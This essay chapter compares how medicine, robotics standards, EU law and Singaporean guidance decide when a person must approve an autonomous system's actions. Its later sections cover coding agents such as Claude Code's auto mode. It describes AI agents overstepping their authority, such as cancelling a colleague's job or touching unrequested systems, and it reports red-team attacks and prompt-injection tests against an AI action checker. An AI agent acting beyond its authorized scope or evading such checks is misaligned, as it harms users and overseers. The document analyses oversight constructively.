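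Abràmoff and colleagues tested an autonomous system for detecting diabetic retinopathy at ten primary care sites, on 900 people with diabetes who had no known history of retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and got four hours of training, so the trial tested the system with the kind of people likely to use it. Specialists at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the system's results were judged against their grades.

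Among the 819 patients with complete results, the software detected 87.2 percent of those with more than mild disease and cleared 90.7 percent of the others. The trial's targets, set in advance, were 85 and 82.5 percent. Abràmoff had founded the company that makes the system, though the outside reading centre gives some protection against bias.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. At those rates, the software would find 87 of them and miss 13, and it would also refer 84 healthy people, who would see a specialist unnecessarily. Missing a case is worse, but the disease usually progresses slowly and the patient should be back in a year. Letting a machine decide alone is therefore easier to justify here than in a case such as a suspected stroke.

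The maker also carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for wrong results when clinics use the system as authorized. This closes much of the responsibility gap, since a family doctor who can't read a retinal image shouldn't be blamed when the software misreads one. In 2019, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems should accept such liability.

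The company is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the test as LumineticsCore. The FDA has since authorized competing systems, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In 2024, Wolf and colleagues published a randomized trial of 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the autonomous test during a clinic visit completed an eye examination, compared with 22 percent of those referred to a specialist in the usual way. But only 64 percent of the patients with abnormal results then saw a specialist. The maker's liability doesn't cover those who didn't, because their test results were correct.

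### Standards for robots at home

A robot that helps an old person at home usually doesn't need approval from an authority like the FDA. Its maker assesses the risks, often using voluntary standards. Three British and international documents have shaped what those assessments include.

The *Principles of Robotics*, which a group of experts drew up for two British research councils in 2010, make humans, not robots, the responsible agents. They also call for a way to find out who is legally responsible for any robot, and they forbid designs that deceive vulnerable users. They don't require a person to approve a robot's actions.

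BS 8611, a British standard published in 2016 and revised in 2023, turns such principles into a method. Designers list ethical hazards, such as loss of privacy or a patient's growing dependence on the machine, then estimate and reduce the risks, much as they would for physical hazards. The standard is guidance, so a company can't fail it as it could fail a safety test.

ISO 13482, an international safety standard from 2014, covers robots that fetch things, carry people or help them move. To deal with wrong autonomous decisions, it lets the designer either make the decisions more reliable or limit the harm a wrong one can do, for instance by restricting the robot's speed and force. Robots also need a way for a person to stop them at any time, but they can cross a room without anyone's prior approval.

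All three documents address collisions better than conversations. A limit on force, for example, protects a patient from a robot's arm, but it doesn't specify what the robot should do when she asks it to keep a secret.

### The patient who asks a robot to say nothing

Suppose a robot brings an 82-year-old woman her tablets each morning. One day she refuses her blood thinner and asks the robot not to tell anyone.

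The patient's refusal is the easier question, because an adult who understands the consequences may decline medicine, even unwisely. The German commission discusses a very similar case as a comparison with cars. It accepts robots that lay out a patient's medicine but objects to robots that force her to take it, because commands that people must obey deny them the right to decide for themselves. So the robot may remind her and explain what the tablet is for, but it shouldn't hide the tablet in her food or nag her until she gives in.

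Secrecy is harder because it affects what other people do. If her nurse believes she is taking the drug, he may misread her next blood test or raise the dose. She may have a good reason for not taking it that he needs to know, such as nosebleeds, or she may be confused in a way the robot can't recognize. But if the robot reports every remark to her family, it is spying on her in her own home, and she may learn to throw the tablets away where it can't see.

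In 2010, the philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson programmed a small robot to remind a patient to take medication, and to notify the doctor of a missed dose only once the danger from waiting became serious enough. A doctor first entered how much harm a missed dose could do and how quickly. The robot might never notify the doctor about a missed vitamin tablet, but for a blood thinner the doctor might allow it to wait only until six in the evening.

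This handles timing well but not the promise. If the robot says "I won't tell anyone" and then contacts the nurse at six, it has deceived her. It would be better for the robot to say at once that it can't keep this secret, and that it will tell the nurse at six if she still hasn't taken the tablet but won't tell her daughter. She can then change her mind or call the nurse herself.

That is fair only if she agreed to the reporting rule before the robot arrived. She may now be withdrawing her consent, which she has every right to do, but I don't think the robot can settle this, because it would have to judge whether she is thinking clearly. It can pass the question to the nurse, who can talk to her and change the rule. If she had rejected any reporting from the start, she should have got a robot that doesn't track her medicine, even if her family preferred one that does. The care provider that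 sets the rule should be responsible for it, and the maker should be responsible if the robot fails to follow it.

### Four fields compared

| | Driverless taxi | Bone-milling robot | Eye test | Home care robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision delegated | Every driving manoeuvre | How to carry out the planned cuts | Whether to refer the patient | When to move, remind or report |
| Who approved it | State regulators | The FDA, then the surgeon for each patient | The FDA | Usually the maker and the care provider |
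| Evidence beforehand | Mostly the company's own testing | Tests and comparison with existing devices | A trial with 900 patients | A risk assessment |
| Who answers for harm | The operator or maker | The surgeon, hospital or maker | The maker, for wrong results in authorized use | The maker or care provider |
| Main limit | Roads, areas and conditions | One bone and one approved plan | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of eye disease | Speed, force and agreed reporting rules |

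In three of the four fields, people granted autonomy mainly by setting limits in advance. Nobody approves each turn a robotaxi makes or each eye test result. Surgery is the exception, because a surgeon approves a plan for each patient, though not each movement of the cutter. This approval is useful because every patient's anatomy differs and the cuts are permanent, and it is practical because the surgeon has time to study the scan beforehand.

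The taxi's limits are about where and when it can drive, but that description is too narrow for the other machines. The eye test is safe enough to work alone largely because it can give only a few answers, none of which starts a treatment. The care robot is limited in how hard it can push and whom it can share information with. In these fields, as in the proposed limits on weapons, restricting what a machine can do matters as much as restricting the surroundings it works in.

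When limits are set in advance, the machine or someone watching it has to notice when it reaches them, a weakness that approving each action doesn't share. An eye clinic can check a patient's age and medical history before the test begins, but a driverless taxi has to recognize a closed freeway lane while approaching it at speed, and Waymo's cars sometimes drove into one.

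## How AI design guidance and law decide when a person must approve

A regulator can list the roads a robotaxi may use, but it is much harder to list everything an AI agent or a scoring program might do, because similar software may sort job applicants in one office and benefit claims in another. Lawmakers and standards bodies have therefore written general rules. Most of these let companies decide which actions need a person's approval, though they differ in how much they constrain that decision.

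### Guidelines from 2019

In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The first of its seven requirements is human agency and oversight, which a system can meet with a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. The group defined "in the loop" as the ability to intervene in every decision cycle, which it said is neither possible nor desirable in many cases.

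Under the guidelines, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, other things being equal. The guidelines don't specify which actions need which arrangement. A bank, for example, can't have an employee approve every block on a stolen card, because the thief would be gone by then, so it would have to test the software more thoroughly beforehand. Extra testing is a sensible way to deal with errors, but it works less well for consent, because testing can't give permission on a patient's behalf.

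The IEEE, an international association of engineers, published *Ethically Aligned Design* in the same year. One of its principles is that a system's makers should specify the knowledge and skill its operators need. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard, adds a procedure in which a design team asks the people a system will affect what they value, then turns the answers into requirements. A team might learn that hospital patients want a nurse to confirm every change to their medicine. The standard doesn't guarantee such a requirement, which depends on whom the team asks and how it weighs their answers.

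### Article 14: the power to step in

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include software for hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI in products such as medical devices. The table paraphrases the first four paragraphs of the current text, from the European Commission's *Article 14*, and applies them to a hypothetical program that ranks job applicants.

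| Paragraph | What the law requires | For the ranking program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use | A recruiter can see the ranking and the reasons for it |
| 2 | Oversight aimed at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | It looks for discrimination, and allows for recruiters who read only the top ten names |
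| 3 | Measures that fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting | Automatic rejection needs stronger measures than a suggested order |
| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's limits and spot anomalies | The recruiter knows that it handles career breaks badly |
| 4(b) | They can stay aware of automation bias | Her training covers the temptation to follow the ranking |
| 4(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 70 is a rank or a probability |
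| 4(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | She can interview the person it ranked last |
| 4(e) | They can intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state | She can stop it before it sends out rejections |

None of these paragraphs requires a person to approve anything. If the program sends its rejections while the recruiter is away, the employer may still have complied, provided the recruiter had a real chance to intervene. Article 14 mostly gives people the power to intervene, and its requirement that they understand the system's limits is close to the tracing condition for meaningful human control.

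The company that makes the system has to make this oversight possible, and the organisation that uses it has to assign people to do it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires those people to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The housing clerk who approved closures without knowing about the 90-day rule would not qualify. The organisation must also suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think that following the instructions may present a risk of the kind the Act defines.

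The main weakness is that neither article sets a minimum for how many mistakes overseers must catch. An employer could appoint a trained recruiter with full authority who still misses most mistakes. The word "effectively" in paragraph 1 could support a stricter reading that requires the maker to have evidence that oversight works, as Ben Green proposed for government algorithms. A warning on the screen would be weak evidence, because people can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it.

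Paragraph 5 does require approval before anyone acts on a match from remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm the match.

How much the second person adds depends on how independent the two are. Suppose each misses 40 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16 percent. But they may be looking at the same blurry photograph, so the second person might miss 80 percent of the false matches that fooled the first, and 32 percent would get through. The word "separately" therefore matters, and an office that shows the second person the first one's answer would defeat the purpose of the second check.

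The law allows an exception for police, migration, border control and asylum if the two-person rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do the most damage in these settings because it may lead to an arrest or a deportation. Even then, police who use such a system on recorded material to search for a suspect generally need authorization from a judge or a similar authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. They also must not make a decision that harms someone legally based on the match alone.

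Most of this isn't yet in force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2, 2027, as the starting date for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date from August 2, 2026. Until then, Europeans who want a person to review a machine's decision about them must rely mainly on an older law.

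### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the right applies when a decision is about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal or similarly significant effects.

An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The organisation must then provide safeguards. These may include a right to obtain human intervention, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

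Unlike with an approval prompt, the machine decides first, and a person reviews the decision only if the applicant asks. An applicant who doesn't know about the right to ask, or who needs the loan tomorrow, may get no review. The advantage is that the applicant has a stronger reason to notice a mistake than a reviewer with a hundred files to get through.

An organisation might try to escape Article 22 by putting a person between the machine and the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice considered a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency about her data, it gave her the score and a general outline of the method but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued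 that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

The CJEU held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A narrower reading would have left a gap, because the agency, which understood the score, would have had no duty to explain it, and the lender might not have had the information to fulfil its own duty to do so. The CJEU described such scoring as prohibited in principle, so SCHUFA would need one of the three exceptions.

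The ruling's test is how much of the outcome the machine has already settled, rather than who formally decides. In that respect it resembles Chiodo and colleagues' idea of trivial monitoring, in which the person can only accept or stop an output the machine has already fixed. European data-protection regulators had already issued similar guidance, under which human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

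The test is hard to apply when scores are accurate, though. Suppose one loan officer reads every file and agrees with the score 99 times in 100 because the score is accurate, while a colleague agrees every time without opening a file. Their records look nearly the same, but only the first officer is exercising judgment. To tell them apart, a court would have to ask what each would have done with a wrong score. A bank could find out by putting a few wrong scores into practice files.

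### Singapore's two texts

For AI agents, the most specific official guidance on approval comes from Singapore. Two texts from 2026 cover much of the same ground. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose steering committee included Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), came out of a meeting in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of companies that build the most advanced AI. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and the tenth is human oversight.

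Under that principle, people should make decisions at defined points, because they can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. These points depend on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Between those points, people may monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use another AI system to help. If an agent proves reliable, its users can relax the approval requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

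The second text is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It is guidance for companies that use agents. The government launched it in January at the World Economic Forum, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in the world. It suggests four kinds of checkpoint that may need human approval:

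- **High stakes.** The agent wants to edit sensitive data or make a final decision in a field such as medicine.
- **Irreversible effects.** It wants to delete data permanently, send a message or make a payment.
- **Unusual behaviour.** It picks a delivery route twice as long as normal.
- **Limits set by the user.** It wants to spend more than she allows.

The third trigger is a useful addition to the criteria because it works even when nobody foresaw the particular danger. A route twice the usual length may be safe, but somebody should find out why the agent chose it.

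The two texts complement each other, and Bengio and colleagues cite the four triggers. They emphasise how permission should change as evidence about the agent accumulates. IMDA says more about the approvers. It recommends tracking how often they reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, and looking for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from the others'. For high-risk actions, a company can require approvers to write down their reasons. If no approver is reachable, or the agent attempts a new kind of action that no policy covers, the system should refuse.

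A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers have stopped reading or that the agent makes few bad requests. Planting known bad requests among the real ones would show which is true. A reviewer who normally catches 60 percent of bad requests would miss five in a row only about 1 percent of the time, so five straight misses would be a clear warning.

Relaxing approval creates a problem of its own, because a company that stops reviewing an agent's actions also stops learning about its mistakes. One of IMDA's case studies shows a way round this. Dayos, a software company, scores each type of request to its internal IT helpdesk by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review is realistic. It then assigns the requests to three tiers:

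| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the employee who made it, without an engineer |
| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | Propose a fix that an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software for live systems | Nothing |

A reviewer audits a sample of the first tier every two weeks. The sample has to be fairly large to be useful. If the agent mishandles 1 in 50 requests, an audit of 50 requests has about a 36 percent chance of finding no mistakes.

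Dayos treats everything in the first tier as fully reversible, which seems too generous. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can lock the account again, but the impostor will still know what he has read. The criteria are sound, but whoever applies them has to consider the worst plausible version of an action as well as the usual one.

### What Claude Code may do without asking

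Claude Code's "auto mode" turns similar criteria into rules that software enforces. The mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans on August 14, 2026, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, according to Anthropic, an action goes through one of three routes:

1. **Reading and searching.** The agent can do this freely, because it changes nothing. Users can also allow specific commands in advance, though auto mode suspends permissions so broad that they would let almost anything through.
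2. **Editing files inside the project.** The agent can do this freely too, since the developer can review the edits later and restore an earlier version.
3. **Everything else.** A second AI model checks the action before it happens. This covers running commands, contacting websites and changing files outside the project.

The second model in effect checks whether the action could do harm and whether the user agreed to it. More than 20 rules describe the harms, such as destroying data, weakening security or interfering with other people's work. By default, the model treats whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorized. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent finds a job with a similar name, the model should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to a colleague. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction.

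The check has two stages. First, a fast filter approves or blocks each action, erring towards blocking. The model reasons through the case only if the filter blocks the action, and then often lets it proceed. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions, and the second stage cut that to 0.4 percent. But the share of overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent.

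If 1 action in 1,000 oversteps, over a million actions the second stage avoids about 81,000 needless blocks and lets through about 104 more oversteps. The company is in effect judging that avoiding about 780 needless blocks is worth one extra overstep. That judgment is reasonable if the typical overstep creates a stray file, but terrible if it deletes a customer database.

When the second model blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the person. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends instead, which fits IMDA's advice to refuse by default. Needless blocks alone should rarely trigger either limit. At a rate of 0.4 percent, 20 needless blocks would take about 5,000 ordinary actions, so a session that reaches 20 much sooner probably has a real problem.

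The same choices arise for CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. The default rules that IMDA describes leave more of the decisions to a person.

| Action | Claude Code in auto mode | CodeBuddy by default |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Allowed | Allowed |
| Editing project files | Allowed | A person approves, and the approval lasts for the session |
| Running a command | A second model checks | A person approves, and the approval then lasts for that project or command |
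| Contacting a website | A second model checks | A person approves |

Once a developer approves a command in CodeBuddy, that approval serves as prior authorization for later runs, unless the software detects something suspicious and requests approval again. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language, which gives the developer better grounds for refusing.

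OpenAI published a third set of rules for Operator, an agent it released in 2025 that used websites on a person's behalf. Bengio and colleagues describe three tiers in these rules: Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks altogether. The second tier is unusual because it requires the user's attention rather than her consent. This suits email, where a series of clicks may do harm even though each one looks harmless, but it also removes much of the benefit of having an agent. OpenAI has since given its coding agent, Codex, an automated reviewer as well.

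### A second model as the approver

The main argument for replacing the human approver is that tired people do the job badly, as the experiment with paid testers showed. Three doubts remain about the replacement.

The first concerns shared blind spots. When Anthropic described the design, the second model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic had trained both the agent and its checker. The designers reduced one source of shared error by hiding the agent's explanations from the checker, but that doesn't help if both models misread an instruction in the same way.

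Ghanem's ratio *ρ* would measure this, and Anthropic's results allow a very rough estimate. The checker missed 17 percent of Claude's real oversteps and 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, which gives a ratio of about 3. But the two sets contained different kinds of action, and the artificial ones may have been easier to recognize. A fair test would compare the same kinds of overstep by Claude and by other companies' agents.

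Outside testing can find some blind spots. According to Anthropic, the safety company Apollo Research wrote artificial attacks on the checker, and the share of attacks the checker missed fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic made improvements. In another outside test, which Anthropic commissioned, hidden instructions in web pages and files failed to hijack any of three Claude models in auto mode in 720 attempts. But only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded even without auto mode or any other extra safeguard, so this test is much stronger evidence about the models than about the checker. The attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and resisting attacks in all 72 is compatible with a weakness in up to 4 percent of scenarios.

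Unclear consent is the harder problem because only the user knows what she meant. In the earlier tests, the checker usually recognized the danger but read too much into something the user had said. Anthropic reports that it tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. An obvious remedy is to ask the user whenever an action is dangerous and her permission for it depends on how a vague phrase is interpreted. She would get more questions than she does now, but only she could answer them, which is a better use of her attention than a hundred prompts about harmless commands.

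The last doubt is who is responsible for a mistake. If the checker approves a command that wipes a company's records, no person consented to it. The developer may never have chosen auto mode, since it was the default, and she may not know how often the checker fails. Anthropic knows the failure rate, but the developer gave the instruction and her employer owned the records. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn about this split between knowledge and responsibility.

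Defenders can point out that the old arrangement only looked more accountable. A developer who clicked "yes" for the two-hundredth time that day was easy to blame but had hardly decided anything. This is a reason to move some of the responsibility to the company that supplies the checker. The maker of the diabetic eye test accepted liability for wrong results when its software replaced a doctor's reading. A similar commitment from the checker's supplier would give it a financial reason to reduce the 17 percent.

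The evidence so far seems to justify letting a second model approve actions in place of a person when a developer can inspect and undo the work, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic or testers it paid. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when the stakes for live systems are high. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires "natural persons" to oversee high-risk systems, so a second model could support those overseers but couldn't replace them.

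### The case against fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, would draw a firmer line. Their paper *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) grades agents by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model only processes text. At successively higher levels, it chooses which part of the program runs next, which tools to use, and whether to continue with another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

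Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The more control people hand over to an agent, the more ways it has to harm them.
2. These harms can compound. An agent with access to private files can leak them, and one that acts on a false belief can do damage before anyone notices.
3. Agents that leave people some control offer many of the same benefits at a lower risk.
4. So developers shouldn't build agents that leave people none.

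They support this with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews went to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. They suggest that a fully autonomous system would have had nobody to make that comparison.

One reply is that the top level doesn't separate what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. Claude Code routinely writes and runs new code, which would put it at the top of the scale, but it does so under rules it isn't supposed to change. Mitchell and colleagues are mainly worried about agents that can act beyond the limits people have set. If the ban covers only those agents, few companies would acknowledge that they sell one. The ban would still have some effect, because developers would have to show that the limits hold.

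The first premise is also too general, because handing over control sometimes makes people safer, as with an airbag or a car that stops when its driver doesn't respond. Defenders can reply that these machines do one narrow thing, while a general agent with more freedom can fail in more ways. This seems right for agents, but it makes the range of possible actions the main danger, and a company can restrict that range without requiring human approval.

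Feng and colleagues raise the possibility of a closed environment. An agent that tests drug designs in a simulation with no outside connections could run unsupervised for a week and at worst waste electricity. Mitchell and colleagues could accept this as long as the simulation is truly isolated, since people would still control what leaves it.

The practical objection is that someone else will build such agents anyway, and defenders of computer networks may then need machines that respond as fast as the attackers' do. Speed is a good reason to let a defensive agent block an address or disconnect a server within agreed limits, but not to remove the limits, since an unlimited agent could by mistake cause the same damage as an attacker. The argument of Mitchell and colleagues therefore succeeds against agents that nobody can restrain, but is less useful for judging the much larger number that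 people can partly restrain.

### When a model doesn't stay within its authority

A model's failure to keep to the limits people set can also be reason enough for its developer not to release it. For example, a company might plan to launch a model next month but find in its own tests that the model doesn't reliably stay within its authorized scope.

A model can be excellent at its tasks and still fail such a test, for example by fixing a fault in a system that its user never asked it to touch. Nearly every arrangement in the texts above depends on the agent passing it. A spending limit or a rule to stop before deleting anything does little if the agent treats it as optional, unless something outside the agent enforces it.

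"Reliably" is a hard standard to meet for a product with many users. If agents take a million actions a day and overstep in 1 of every 10,000, they overstep 100 times a day. Most of these oversteps might be trivial, but the company couldn't know beforehand which ones would be.

The company could consider a narrower release, with fewer tools and stronger outside barriers, but the model would be less useful and safety would depend entirely on the barriers. Waiting is more cautious, but it puts the company at a disadvantage if competitors keep releasing new models. If the company runs the tests and judges the results itself, it can also decide alone when the model is reliable enough.
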